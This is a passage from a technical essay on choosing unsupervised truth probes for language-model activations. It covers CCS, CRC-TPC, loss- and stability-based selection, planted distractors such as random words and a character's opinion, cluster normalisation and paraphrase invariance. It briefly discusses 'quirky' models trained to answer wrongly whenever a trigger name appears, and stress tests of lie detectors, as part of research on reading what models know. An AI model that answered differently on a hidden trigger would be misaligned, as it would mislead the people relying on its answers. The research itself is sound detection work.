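Results with labelled data suggest how much such a rule can help under favourable conditions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers trained each type of probe from 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest loss on a labelled validation set. This lowered the test loss by an average of 0.008 compared with the median seed. Changing the type of probe mattered much more, with a median-seed loss of 0.064 for a simple linear probe and 0.025 for the best design. Seed selection may help CCS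 more, because its runs can differ more than supervised ones. But a labelled validation loss measures how well a probe predicts the labels, which the CCS loss does not.

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* followed the original rule of keeping the lowest-loss run out of ten, so its accuracies show how the rule performs. On film and product reviews it did well, with accuracies above 90% on three of the four sets of activations. Two other cases went badly:

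| Activations and dataset | CCS, lowest loss of ten | Random probes | Top principal component | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder, BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 52% | 60% | 78% | 89% |
| DeBERTa, AG News (news topics) | 50% | 65% | 83% | 94% |

In both cases the activations contained the right answers, and the average random direction did better than the run with the lowest loss. All ten runs may have been poor, in which case the rule could not have selected a good one, but the user would still have ended up with a poor probe.

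The choice between encoder and decoder looks riskier still. On BoolQ, a CCS probe on UnifiedQA's encoder gave much more confident outputs than one on its decoder, but was only 52% accurate. The decoder probe was 98% accurate, even though its outputs clustered around 0.5. The same paper gives no losses for this comparison, so we can't be certain which probe the rule would have chosen. But confidence is one of the two things the loss measures, and outputs near 0.5 add about 0.25 per pair to the loss, so a user going by loss could easily have chosen the encoder.

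Comparing losses across layers is also less fair than comparing them across runs on the same activations, because activations from different layers differ in noise and scale. A layer can have a low loss simply because some irrelevant feature has very little noise there.

### Why near-ties go to prominent features

The variance identity from the first section helps to explain which features win. Let A and B again be the positions of the two halves along some direction. Centring makes both means zero, so the variance of the pair differences becomes

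Var(A − B) = [E(A²) + E(B²)] − 2E(AB)

where E stands for the average over all pairs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* calls the part in brackets confidence and the last part consistency. The bracket is large when the halves lie far from zero, which is also where a probe's outputs approach 0 or 1.

Both parts grow with the square of the spread, so the total depends both on how reliably a feature flips under negation and on how strongly the model represents it. Suppose truth is perfectly consistent but weakly represented, with the two halves of each pair at +1 and −1. Its confidence and consistency parts are 2 each, for a total of 4. Suppose another feature puts every half at +3 or −3, but puts both halves on the same side in a fifth of the pairs. Its confidence part is 18 and its consistency part is 10.8, for a total of 28.8. CRC-TPC takes the direction with the highest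 total, so it would choose the second feature.

CCS is stricter, because the sigmoid limits how much a large spread can make up for contradictions. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* measured how much stricter by replacing the CCS loss with a simpler one, to be made as small as possible over directions of fixed length:

L = λ E[(A + B)²] − (1 − λ) E[(A − B)²]

The first term penalises variation that the halves share, and the second rewards variation that separates them. With λ = 0, the objective is nearly the same as that of CRC-TPC. The directions most similar to those of CCS came from a λ above 0.95 in 19 of 20 combinations of activations and dataset. At λ = 0.98, shared variation counts 49 times as heavily as separating variation, so the reward outweighs the penalty only if a direction's shared variation is below about 2% of its separating variation.

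Many features can pass that test, but the second term favours the most prominent of them, as it does in the original loss. For example, suppose two features are perfectly consistent, one with its halves at +1 and −1 and the other at +3 and −3. If the probe for each has a weight of 1, both consistency terms are zero, but the confidence term is σ(−1)² ≈ 0.072 for the faint feature and σ(−3)² ≈ 0.0022 for the prominent one, about 32 times less. Tripling the weight of the faint feature's probe would remove this difference, and with unlimited weights both losses approach zero. But training stops after 1,000 steps and usually penalises large weights, so the prominent feature ends up with the lower loss.

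### How much of the work the contrast pairs do

If a feature's prominence largely determines which direction a probe finds, the CCS loss might not be what makes CCS accurate. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with observing that CRC-TPC is almost as accurate as CCS without using the CCS loss. In the averages Burns and colleagues published, the gap was only about one percentage point. A third method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two clumps, did about as well as CRC-TPC. All three methods start from the same contrast pairs, centred in the same way. On Emmons's account, the accuracy comes mostly from the pairs, and almost any standard method finds the right direction given these pairs.

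This argument counts against choosing the probe with the lowest loss. If a method can ignore the CCS loss and do almost as well, then a low loss adds little to what the pairs already provide. Consistency may still matter, because the variance of the differences partly measures it.

Averages also hide large differences in both directions. Schouten and Bloem found that CCS reached 99% on the city statements at the full stop, where CRC-TPC reached only 51%. On Amazon reviews, again at the full stop, CCS reached 93% and CRC-TPC 53%, so the loss clearly did something there that variance alone could not. With DeBERTa on AG News, the top principal component did better, at 83% compared with 50% for CCS. Emmons's point seems right when truth is the most prominent difference left within the pairs. When it isn't, the choice of method matters a great deal, and a user without labels doesn't know which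 situation applies.

### Three planted distractors

Farquhar and colleagues added the rival feature themselves, so they knew what it was. Each experiment compares a default prompt with an altered one. They trained CCS with the symmetric loss from 50 random seeds and scored the probes on both the right answer and the rival. They reported every seed instead of only the one with the lowest loss, so their results show the full range of probes a user would have to choose from. Their main results come from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model.

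In an experiment with random words, the task was to say whether a film review was positive or negative. In the altered version, the researchers added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" in the other half. CCS, CRC-TPC and k-means (a standard clustering method) all did well with the default prompt, but their accuracy fell to about 50% with the added words. CRC-TPC and k-means sorted the pairs by the added word instead. The CCS results had two peaks, and a substantial number of seeds identified the word with 100% accuracy. The seeds differed only in their random starting weights.

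The word matters even though both halves of a pair contain it, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* explains why. Suppose that the model also represents the combination of the label and the word after it. The difference between the two halves is then v + u on Banana questions and v − u on Shed questions, where v is the effect of changing the label and u is the extra effect due to the word. Centring over the whole dataset subtracts the average difference, v, leaving +u on half of the questions and −u on the other half. Along the direction of u, the two halves of each pair lie on opposite sides, as they would for truth.

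Results on other data support the idea that a feature's prominence determines whether a method finds it. On DBpedia, a dataset of short encyclopedia texts sorted by topic, truth lay along the first principal component and the added word along the second. CRC-TPC and k-means found the truth, while CCS sometimes found the truth and sometimes the word. Flan-T5-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the added words, although its CCS results still had two peaks.

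The second experiment used a more realistic distractor, a stated opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everybody copies, and ended with her randomly chosen verdict on the review, either "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". On Chinchilla, the probes predicted Alice's verdict accurately but the review's own sentiment poorly. This time the CCS results had a single peak. One mention of the verdict was enough to make the probes follow it on Chinchilla and T5, while Flan-T5-XXL needed about five.

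Word matching alone could explain this result, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, which would make it a close relative of the Banana experiment.

In the third experiment, Alice's opinion is only implied, and the prompt contains no word to be matched. The model had to choose the topic of a DBpedia text from two options, after three worked examples answered by Alice. In the altered prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and the text explained that she avoids saying "company" because she dislikes capitalism. She gave no answer to the final question. Half of the questions were about companies, and the researchers used only the other half to fix each probe's sign. A probe that followed Alice would therefore get the company questions wrong.

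Almost half of the 50 CCS probes gave Alice's answers on company questions. These probes did well on the other topics, so they had learned the task there. CRC-TPC and k-means remained accurate on companies. The effect didn't appear clearly in the smaller models. Probes on Flan-T5-XXL were accurate throughout, and those on T5 mostly learned to tell companies from everything else.

One can dispute what counts as the right answer in the two experiments with Alice. In the third experiment, the text to be judged true or false ends by stating which choice Alice makes. Given what the prompt says about her, it is true that she picks the wrong topic, so a perfect truth probe might well report her choice. Similarly, in the second experiment, a speaker who always copies Alice does think what Alice thinks. This objection has some merit, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with random words, because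 no reading of a film review makes "Banana" the correct answer.

The third result matters most for lowest-loss selection. If a little under half of all runs follow Alice, then ten runs will include both kinds of probe more than 99% of the time, and the choice between them will depend on the loss. Farquhar and colleagues plotted accuracies, but comparing the two groups' losses would test the rule most directly. The outcome is easier to guess for the random words, where a Banana probe would probably have the lowest loss. Every text plainly contains one word or the other, so a probe for the word can be confident on every pair, whereas many reviews have mixed sentiment.

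### Removing distractors before training

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* responds by changing the data that CCS sees and leaving the loss alone. Its method, cluster normalisation, has four steps:

1. For each pair, average the activations of the two halves. Anything on which the halves take opposite values, such as the label or the truth, should cancel out, while anything they share remains.
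2. Group these averages with a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself. In the random-word data, the Banana pairs should end up apart from the Shed pairs.
3. Within each cluster, centre and rescale the "Yes" halves and the "No" halves separately.
4. Train CCS or CRC-TPC on the result.

In the notation used above, the average difference among Banana pairs is v + u, so centring within that cluster removes u along with v. The same happens to v − u among the Shed pairs. The experiments used Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and fitted 50 probes per setting. These are the mean accuracies on the right answer when the prompt contained a distractor:

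| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CRC-TPC | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| CRC-TPC with cluster normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Supervised probe | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Cluster normalisation produced large gains on random words, and these mostly held up on five other models. The results for Alice's stated opinion were more mixed. CCS improved a great deal and CRC-TPC hardly at all, while probes on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, did worse with normalisation. Even without normalisation, only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed Alice. Most of the others performed near chance, so they failed differently from the probes on Chinchilla.

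The method depends on the averages containing no information about the right answers, which the paper lists as a possible limitation. With film reviews, for example, both halves of a pair contain the same review, so its sentiment survives the averaging. If the algorithm grouped the pairs by sentiment, all the pairs in a cluster would have the same right answer, and centring would erase the truth along with the distractor. The gains show that this did not happen on a large scale, but it may account for part of the remaining gap to the supervised probe. Small clusters carry a similar risk. The experiments allowed clusters as small as five pairs, and when answers are evenly split, five random pairs all share the same answer about 6% of the time.

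The implied-opinion result did not replicate on three models of up to about eight billion parameters. Ordinary CCS was accurate in nearly every run, and no probe came close to following Alice's opinion on company questions. *Cluster-norm* suggests that these models are too small to represent her opinion prominently. That explanation is incomplete, because the same models did follow her opinion when prompted directly. On company questions, the accuracy of Mistral-7B's own answers fell from 96% to 39%, and that of Llama-3-8B's from 97% to 17%. The models must have computed Alice's opinion, even if they did not represent it strongly in the activations the probes read. This is encouraging for CCS, because the probes stayed accurate even when the models' own answers were wrong.

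It also means that cluster normalisation has not been tested with the implied opinion as a real distractor, and there is reason to doubt it would help. Alice's answers are false on company questions and true on the others. If the algorithm put the company questions in their own cluster, her answers there would be as evenly balanced as the true ones, so centring would remove neither. The paper states that the method does not separate a model's knowledge from the knowledge of a character it simulates. This problem also remains open for probes trained with labels. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found it with models playing characters who hold false beliefs.

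### What a high loss can reject

A high loss on fresh pairs may come only from a badly chosen scale, so a user should correct the scale before rejecting a probe. The user can do this without labels by keeping the probe's direction, refitting its scale and constant on some unlabelled pairs, and measuring the loss on others. If the loss stays near 0.2, no single boundary along that direction puts the two statements in most pairs clearly on opposite sides, and the user can reject the probe as a detector that judges one statement at a time.

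A probe with a high loss may still answer paired questions well. Suppose the true half of every pair lies two units above the false half, while the pairs are scattered over a range of 20 units. The sign of the difference gives the right answer every time, but the loss is high because most pairs have both halves on the same side of any boundary. It would be a mistake to reject the labelling because of that loss.

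Accurately reported uncertainty has a similar effect. If a model is 55% sure of each answer and a probe reports this with outputs of 0.55 and 0.45, the consistency term is zero and the confidence term is 0.2025, so the loss is slightly higher than for the constant answer. A probe with the same answers but outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 would have a loss of 0.0001. On hard questions, a well-calibrated truth probe therefore has a higher loss than one that exaggerates the model's confidence. A high loss is a better reason to reject a probe on questions whose answers the model can be expected to know.

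The random-word experiment is evidence against using a low loss to select a probe, since training on that loss repeatedly led to a feature unrelated to the question. A user can repeat the experiment on new data without labels by adding one of two random words to each pair and checking whether the trained probes sort the questions by word. If they do, a low loss on the original pairs is poor evidence that a probe tracks truth. If they don't, the user knows only that this distractor was too weak, and the data may already contain stronger ones.

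## Stability across seeds, samples and prompts

The truth of a statement does not depend on the random seed used to train a probe, or on which other questions are in the training set. A user without labels can therefore retrain a probe many times, varying factors like these, and check whether its answers change. Statisticians have long used the same test in clustering, where an algorithm sorts unlabelled data into groups and nobody knows the right number of groups. Their theory explains much of what the test can show about probes.

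### Measuring instability

In clustering research, instability is the expected distance between the results that one algorithm produces on two random samples. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, writes it as

Instab = E[d(C(S), C(S′))]

where S and S′ are two samples of the same size, C(S) is the clustering that the algorithm builds from S, and E is the average over possible samples. For the distance d, theorists often use the minimal matching distance. This is the share of points that the two clusterings place differently, after renaming the clusters of one so as to make this share as small as possible. The renaming matters because one run may call a group "1" and the next run may call the same group "2".

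Two clusters can be named in only two ways, so the minimal matching distance is the measure D introduced earlier for comparing probes. D is the smaller of m and 1 − m, where m is the share of questions on which two probes disagree. The instability of a training method is the average of D over all pairs of probes trained with it.

D can be small merely because the answers are lopsided. Two unrelated probes that each answer "Yes" to 90% of questions disagree on only 18% of them. To correct for this, Von Luxburg describes shuffling each clustering's labels among the data points, recomputing the instability, and dividing the original value by the shuffled one.

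Users can vary at least four things, and each comparison tests something different:

| What the user varies | What disagreement can reveal | What would stay stable anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Training has several possible end points | Any feature that is clearly the most prominent |
| Data sample | The probe has memorised its training questions | Any feature that recurs across questions |
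| Prompt wording | The answers depend on the wording | Common opinions, which survive rewording |
| Layer | The feature exists in only part of the model | Any feature present in many layers |

Varying the sample is a good way to detect memorised labellings. Two probes that memorise arbitrary labellings of separate question sets will give unrelated answers on a third set, with D near 0.5. The two training sets should overlap as little as possible, because sets that share nearly all their questions will produce similar probes regardless of what the probes track.

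Stability is a poor way to compare different methods. CRC-TPC has no random starting point, so its instability across seeds is zero by construction. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál point out in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* that an algorithm that ignores its data is perfectly stable. The equivalent for probes is a set of random weights chosen once and never trained.

### Fifty seeds and two features

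Suppose a user trains 50 probes from different seeds, and 25 of them track truth while the other 25 track an opinion that has nothing to do with truth. There are 1,225 pairs of probes, and 625 of them consist of a truth probe and an opinion probe. Such a pair disagrees on about half of the questions, so its D is about 0.5, while all other pairs have a D of 0. The instability is

625 × 0.5 / 1,225 ≈ 0.26

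Now suppose that with a second prompt, all 50 probes track the opinion, so the instability is 0. A user who picks the more stable prompt will pick this one, even though it never produces a truth probe.

Uneven splits are no easier to interpret. The instability is about 0.09 whether there are 45 truth probes and 5 opinion probes or the reverse.

High instability does at least prove that something is wrong. Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of two probes, each with its better sign. The probes can only disagree on a question if one of them gets it wrong, so D is at most e₁ + e₂. Averaging over all pairs gives

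average error rate ≥ instability / 2

An instability of 0.26 therefore means that the probes are wrong on at least 13% of the questions on average. Instability sets no useful upper limit on the error rate, because an instability of 0 is compatible with any error rate up to 50%. The lower limit also applies to the average run, not to each one. It is a good reason to distrust a run picked at random, but rejecting all 50 probes in the example would discard the half that are perfect.

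A low average can also hide a serious disagreement about one subject. In the experiment where Alice avoids saying "company", half the questions are about companies. If only one in fourteen were, an even split between probes that follow Alice and probes that don't would give an instability of only about 0.04, although the two kinds of probe would still give opposite answers to every company question. To detect this, the user should align the signs of all the probes on the full set of questions, then compute the plain disagreement m within each subject. Computing D on the company questions alone would give 0, because D treats probes that always disagree as identical.

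### A unique solution need not be the right one

Ben-David and colleagues asked what determines stability when the sample is very large. They studied algorithms that look for the clustering with the lowest loss, and proved that such an algorithm is stable whenever the best clustering is unique. The proof has three steps:

1. With enough data, the algorithm almost always finds a clustering whose loss is close to the lowest possible.
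2. If the best clustering is unique, every clustering with a loss that low must resemble it.
3. The results from two samples therefore both resemble the same clustering, so they resemble each other.

None of these steps requires the best clustering to be meaningful. A partial converse has also been proved. If the data have a symmetry that turns each best clustering into a different one, the algorithm will be unstable however large the sample, because small random differences between samples determine which of the best clusterings it returns.

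In one of their examples, the data are spread evenly over two separate intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. The data plainly form two clusters, but suppose a researcher runs k-means with three. K-means chooses cluster centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre, so it has to split one of the intervals. If the intervals hold equal shares of the data, splitting either one gives the same loss, 0.833, so the result is unstable, which correctly suggests that three is the wrong number.

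But if 51% of the data lie in the second interval, splitting that interval gives a loss of 0.823 and splitting the first gives 0.843. With enough data, k-means always splits the second, so three clusters become perfectly stable even though the number of real clusters hasn't changed. Data spread evenly over a single interval have no clusters at all, yet k-means is stable on them for every number of clusters.

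Exact ties are rare in real data, so Ben-David and colleagues conclude that stability is a poor guide to the number of clusters. The same reasoning applies to probes. Every labelling can in theory reach the same CCS loss, but limited training with limited weights breaks the ties, mostly in favour of prominent features. If the opinion probe has even a slightly lower loss than the others, then with enough data and thorough training, every run should find it. A probe and its mirror image still tie exactly under the symmetric loss, but this does not affect D.

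Chance can reverse a narrow margin between labellings more easily with less data, so instability is most useful for detecting near-ties when the sample is small. Adding questions can remove the disagreement without making the remaining labelling more likely to be true.

### Two clusters are often too few

Von Luxburg is more optimistic about the k-means algorithm used in practice, which starts from random centres and often stops at a local optimum. As a result, the algorithm can "jump" between quite different solutions, as well as "jittering", where the boundary between clusters shifts slightly from sample to sample.

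Instability can be a sign of too many clusters. With two well-separated groups on a line and a sensible choice of starting centres, k-means reliably finds both groups when set to find two clusters. When set to find three, it splits the first group about half the time and the second group the other half. Von Luxburg expects that, more generally, results tend to be unstable with too many clusters and stable with the right number. With too few, they can be either. In one of von Luxburg's examples, k-means with two clusters nearly always merges the same two of three equal-sized groups, but the result becomes unstable if one group is made larger than the others.

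Truth probes usually use too few clusters. A probe always sorts questions into two groups, but if the activations represent both truth and an unrelated opinion, the pair differences form four groups. Farquhar and colleagues saw four distinct groups when they plotted the activations from their experiment with Alice's implied opinion.

Suppose the four groups lie at the corners of a rectangle, with the opinion at +1.1 or −1.1 along one axis and truth at +1 or −1 along the other. The average squared distance to the nearest centre is 1² = 1 when the data are split by opinion and 1.1² = 1.21 when they are split by truth. The split by opinion is the unique best solution, so a k-means algorithm that always finds the minimum will return it every time, although the two opinion values are only 10% farther apart than the two truth values.

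The split by truth is still a local optimum, and some random starts will end there. Disagreement between seeds would then be a sign that the data contain a second feature. But the original CCS procedure keeps only the lowest-loss run out of ten, which hides most of this disagreement. If half of all runs converge to the opinion and these have slightly lower losses, the procedure returns an opinion probe unless none of the ten runs converges to it, which happens about once in a thousand times. The selected probes will agree almost perfectly, even though the individual runs disagree as much as possible. Users should therefore measure instability before discarding any runs.

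The position of the boundary also matters for the opposite mistake, rejecting a truth probe because it is unstable. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that the share of data in a narrow band around the boundary sets an upper limit on instability. When few points lie in the band, small shifts of the boundary change few answers. The reverse does not hold, because some stable clusterings have boundaries that run through dense regions. They also found that, without strong assumptions about the data, there is no guaranteed limit on how far the stability measured on a finite sample can be from the true value.

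A truth probe can easily have many questions near its boundary, because the model may be unsure of the answers or an unbalanced training set may have moved questions with the more common answer towards the boundary. A probe for a balanced but irrelevant feature could then be more stable than the truth probe.

### Looking for stable groups inside the clusters

Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, start from the fact that stability alone generally misses too few clusters. They propose a second requirement, that no cluster should contain a stable partition of its own. Their score is

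Stadion = between-cluster stability − within-cluster stability

The first term measures how well the clustering survives small changes to the data. The second measures how stable the smaller clusterings are when each cluster is itself split into clusters. A good clustering should score near 1 on the first term and near 0 on the second.

In the rectangle example, the split by opinion is stable. But the points on either side of it still divide cleanly by truth, so the second term is high too:

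| Clustering | Between-cluster stability | Within-cluster stability | Stadion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, split by opinion | About 1 | About 1 | About 0 |
| Four clusters | About 1 | About 0 | About 1 |

The low score for two clusters would correctly indicate that a single yes/no feature does not account for the data. However, if truth were the more prominent feature, k-means would split by truth instead and the table would contain the same numbers. The four groups can be divided into two pairs in three ways: by truth, by opinion, or by whether the two match. Each division has two possible signs, so there are six labellings, and the score gives no reason to prefer any of them. The method is therefore better at detecting a rival feature than at choosing between it and truth.

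Mourer and colleagues add random noise to the data instead of resampling it, because resampling a large dataset hardly changes the result when the best solution is unique. They gradually increase the noise until a single cluster scores best. A researcher could do the same with activations, but a feature with a larger spread remains detectable under more noise, so this kind of stability would largely rank probes by prominence.

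Recent work in statistics treats stability as necessary but not sufficient. Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)*, note that simple groupings are often disproportionately stable without being informative. They add a generalisability test, which trains a classifier on the cluster labels from one part of the data and compares its predictions with a fresh clustering of the rest. Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, recommend both tests, along with repeating the analysis under different preprocessing choices. These checks help protect against accidental groupings, but an opinion that the model represents on every question would pass all of them, because it is a real and repeatable feature of the activations.

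### Evidence from seeds and layers

Roger trained CCS probes from ten seeds on single datasets and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. Roger found that CCS always reached roughly the same direction, at least on datasets where the probes were accurate. Roger called a similarity of 0.4 "already quite big" for activations with 1,024 or 4,096 dimensions.

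A cosine similarity of 0.4 is far above chance, since two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. But it corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees, and the angle alone doesn't determine how often two probes disagree. If the pair differences spread equally in all directions, the probes would disagree on about 37% of questions. If the differences lie mainly along one axis and both probes point partly along it, the probes may agree on nearly every question. As with the 20 orthogonal probes, comparing answers with D would be more informative than comparing directions.

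These results suggest that truth probes are fairly stable across seeds when the questions are easy for the model, so false rejection is less of a worry there. They provide little evidence about false selection, because the datasets contained no known rival feature. The distractors that Farquhar and colleagues planted are more informative about false selection. Seed instability would have been a warning sign where the CCS results had two peaks, as they did with the random words, but not where Alice stated her verdict, because the probes on Chinchilla consistently matched it.

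Checking other layers would not have ruled out Alice's verdict either. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment at several layers of Chinchilla, and the probes predicted her verdict at all of them. Agreement across layers of one model is not independent evidence, since each layer builds on the output of the one before.

Roger found that the layer can matter when text follows the answer. CCS normally reads the activations at the answer token, so Roger added a short suffix after it. On GPT-J, a full stop made no difference, but "That's right!" or a request for a mark made CCS much less accurate at the last layer. Probes eight layers earlier lost less accuracy. On UnifiedQA, suffixes had no effect at either depth. Roger tentatively suggests that GPT-J's last layer keeps mainly the information needed to predict the next token, which after a suffix may no longer include whether the answer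 was right.

### Reject the probe or the prompt?

Farquhar and colleagues also tested prompts that someone might choose innocently. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and asked Chinchilla whether a proposed answer was true or false. They compared three wordings:

- The default wording simply gives the question and the proposed answer.
- The literal wording first gives instructions to read each question literally, research it carefully, avoid common myths, and decline to comment unless certain.
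- The professor wording presents the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith.

Accuracy was lower with the default wording than with the literal and professor wordings, especially for CRC-TPC and k-means. True and false answers also formed somewhat clearer groups in the activations with the literal and professor wordings. The differences were less systematic on Flan-T5-XXL, and on T5 most probes performed at chance with every wording.

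A change of wording can affect the model as well as the probe, so Farquhar and colleagues go too far when they argue that a method that detected knowledge should not be affected by an instruction to take questions literally. TruthfulQA had already found that such instructions improve a model's written answers, so they may also lead the model to work out the truth more reliably while it reads. If so, the problem lies in the default prompt, and a user who rejected every probe whose answers changed with the wording would reject the better probes along with the worse ones.

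A probe trained with labels can help decide between the two explanations. If it also does badly under the default wording, the information about truth is probably missing or hard to read. If it does well, the information is there and the unsupervised method has missed it. This happened with Roger's suffixes, where logistic regression stayed accurate at the last layer of GPT-J while CCS did not. The TruthfulQA experiment is harder to judge this way because Farquhar and colleagues report the accuracy of logistic regression on its training data, and a probe with thousands of weights can fit training labels even when the model doesn't represent truth.

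A user without labels could still learn something by exchanging the probes. This check is a suggestion, not a published method:

1. Train one probe on activations from wording A and another on activations from wording B.
2. Apply both probes to both sets of activations, centring each set separately.
3. Compare the four resulting labellings.

If the two probes agree when given the same activations, but both change their answers when the wording changes, they have learned much the same feature and the prompt has altered what the model represents along it. The user should then compare prompts instead of probes. If each probe gives the same answers under both wordings but the two probes disagree with each other, they have learned different features, and the user needs some other way to choose between them.

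The result of any such test depends on which wordings are compared. The literal and professor wordings share nearly all their text, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a probe is robust. But a very different wording may change the question or remove information the model needs, and then even a perfect truth probe should give some different answers.

### Training for stable answers across paraphrases

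Another option is to build stability into the training objective. In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI developed VINC-S (variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision), which extends CRC-TPC by penalizing probes whose scores differ between paraphrases of the same statement.

For each question, the method takes several paraphrases of the "Yes" text and several of the "No" text. The penalty for a direction is

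average over questions of [Var(scores of "Yes" paraphrases) + Var(scores of "No" paraphrases)]

Suppose four paraphrases of one statement score 2, 2, 2 and 2 along one direction, and 5, −1, 5 and −1 along another. Both directions give an average score of 2, but the variance is 0 along the first and 9 along the second. The confidence and consistency parts of the objective use only the averages, so without the penalty the two directions would tie on this statement.

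The full objective looks for the direction w, with length 1, that maximises

wᵀ(αA_conf + βA_inv + γA_cons + σA_sup)w

Each A is a matrix computed from the activations, and the four constants weight these matrices. A_conf rewards variance between questions, A_inv applies the paraphrase penalty, A_cons rewards opposite scores for a statement and its negation, and A_sup uses any available labels. The solution is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue of the combined matrix, so the method needs no random starting point. The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, and the team chose it with labels.

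EleutherAI tested VINC-S on 12 tasks with "quirky" models, trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. The team trained probes on easy questions in prompts containing Alice and measured how well they separated true from false on harder questions in prompts containing Bob. This test is demanding because a probe that only tracked the model's output would fail on Bob's questions.

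The differences between methods were small. Averaged over all layers, with one standardised set of paraphrases, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for CRC-TPC and 0.63 for a supervised probe based on the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements. Every setting that included variance and left out negation consistency tied for the best result, so the gain over CRC-TPC probably came more from dropping the consistency term than from adding the paraphrase penalty. EleutherAI concluded that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful" and called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

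The test was somewhat unfair to the method because the probes read activations after an answer, whereas the models had learned their quirks on prompts that stopped before one. But even a fairer test would probably show only modest gains, because common misconceptions are as stable under rewording as truth is, so the penalty cannot remove them. Also, once training rewards stable answers across paraphrases, that stability is no longer independent evidence for the probe.

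### A larger test from image models

The largest tests of whether stability can replace labels come from research on disentangled representations. Researchers train a neural network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, and they want each number to describe one property, such as an object's shape, colour or position. The networks learn from images without labels, so the researchers face the same difficulty as someone choosing a truth probe. Farquhar and colleagues also make this comparison.

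In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that images alone cannot identify the independent factors that generated them. If one set of independent factors could have generated the data, so could infinitely many others, including sets in which every new factor mixes all the old ones. For example, if two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each follow a standard bell curve, then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve, so no amount of data can show which pair is the original. As with the theorems about CCS, this does not rule out success in practice, because a network's design may favour the right solution on real images.

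Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six training methods, six strengths of regularisation and 50 seeds for each combination. They scored the models using the known properties of the images. On average, the training method explained 37% of the variation in scores, and the method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, so a good seed with poor settings often beat a bad seed with good settings.

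They then looked for a way to identify the good models without labels. The training loss and related scores showed no consistent relation to quality. Choosing settings on a labelled dataset and transferring them worked only a little better:

| Where the chosen settings were tested | Share of trials in which they matched or beat a random model |
|---|---|
| Same dataset and same quality score, new seed | 80.7% |
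| Same dataset, different quality score | 62.6% |
| Different dataset, same quality score | 59.3% |
| Different dataset and different quality score | 54.9% |

Choosing at random would succeed about half the time. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports similar figures and still calls unsupervised model selection an unsolved problem.

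*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) had more success by comparing seeds with one another. Its method assumes that good models resemble each other and that bad models fail in different ways. It trains many models with the same settings but different seeds, then compares them in pairs. A pair scores highly if each informative number in one model's representation matches a single number in the other's, regardless of order and sign. A model's final score is the median over its comparisons.

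In an evaluation of 5,400 models, the method's ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with the rankings from four scores that use labels, or 0.60 when the comparisons also included models with different settings. The label-based scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other, so the method came close to the agreement one could reasonably hope for. In one test, five comparisons per model gave a correlation of 0.51, and 45 gave 0.61. The ranking also had a correlation of 0.8 with the fairness of classifiers built on the models.

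The result from Duan and colleagues is the best evidence that agreement between seeds can identify good solutions, but it depends on conditions that truth probes may not meet. Earlier theoretical work gave them reason to expect good models to converge, because the type of network they used tends to separate properties by how much each one changes the image, and so tends to reach the same separation every time. They warn that this may not hold for other kinds of model. They also found that models that capture only some of the properties often score higher than models that capture all of them. A similar bias among probes would favour a simple, narrow feature over a noisier representation of truth.

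Duan and colleagues also define success more loosely. A model may represent colour by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, and they accept whichever representation the seeds converge on. A truth probe has to find truth specifically, and only its sign is free to vary.

Their score for a model also depends on which other models are in the group, a dependence they call the "herd effect". The score cannot detect a single good model among many bad ones. In the earlier example of 50 probes, 45 track an opinion and 5 track truth. Each opinion probe agrees perfectly with 44 of the other 49, so its median D is 0. Each truth probe disagrees with 45 of the other 49 on about half of the questions, so its median D is about 0.5. Ranking the probes by agreement would put all 45 opinion probes ahead of all 5 truth probes.

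## Agreement among candidate probes

Runs of one method share an objective and a set of activations, so their agreement is weak evidence. A user might do better by collecting candidates from several methods, such as CCS, CRC-TPC and randomly chosen directions, and trusting the majority answer. For example, if 11 probes are each right on 70% of questions and err independently, the majority is right on about 92%.

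The calculation rests on two premises. Each probe must be better than chance, because a majority of 11 independent probes that are each right only 30% of the time is right on about 8% of questions. The probes' errors must also be independent given the truth, meaning that once the right answer to a question is fixed, learning that one probe got it wrong doesn't change the chance that another did. If all 11 probes give identical answers, the majority is right on 70% of questions, the same as any one of them.

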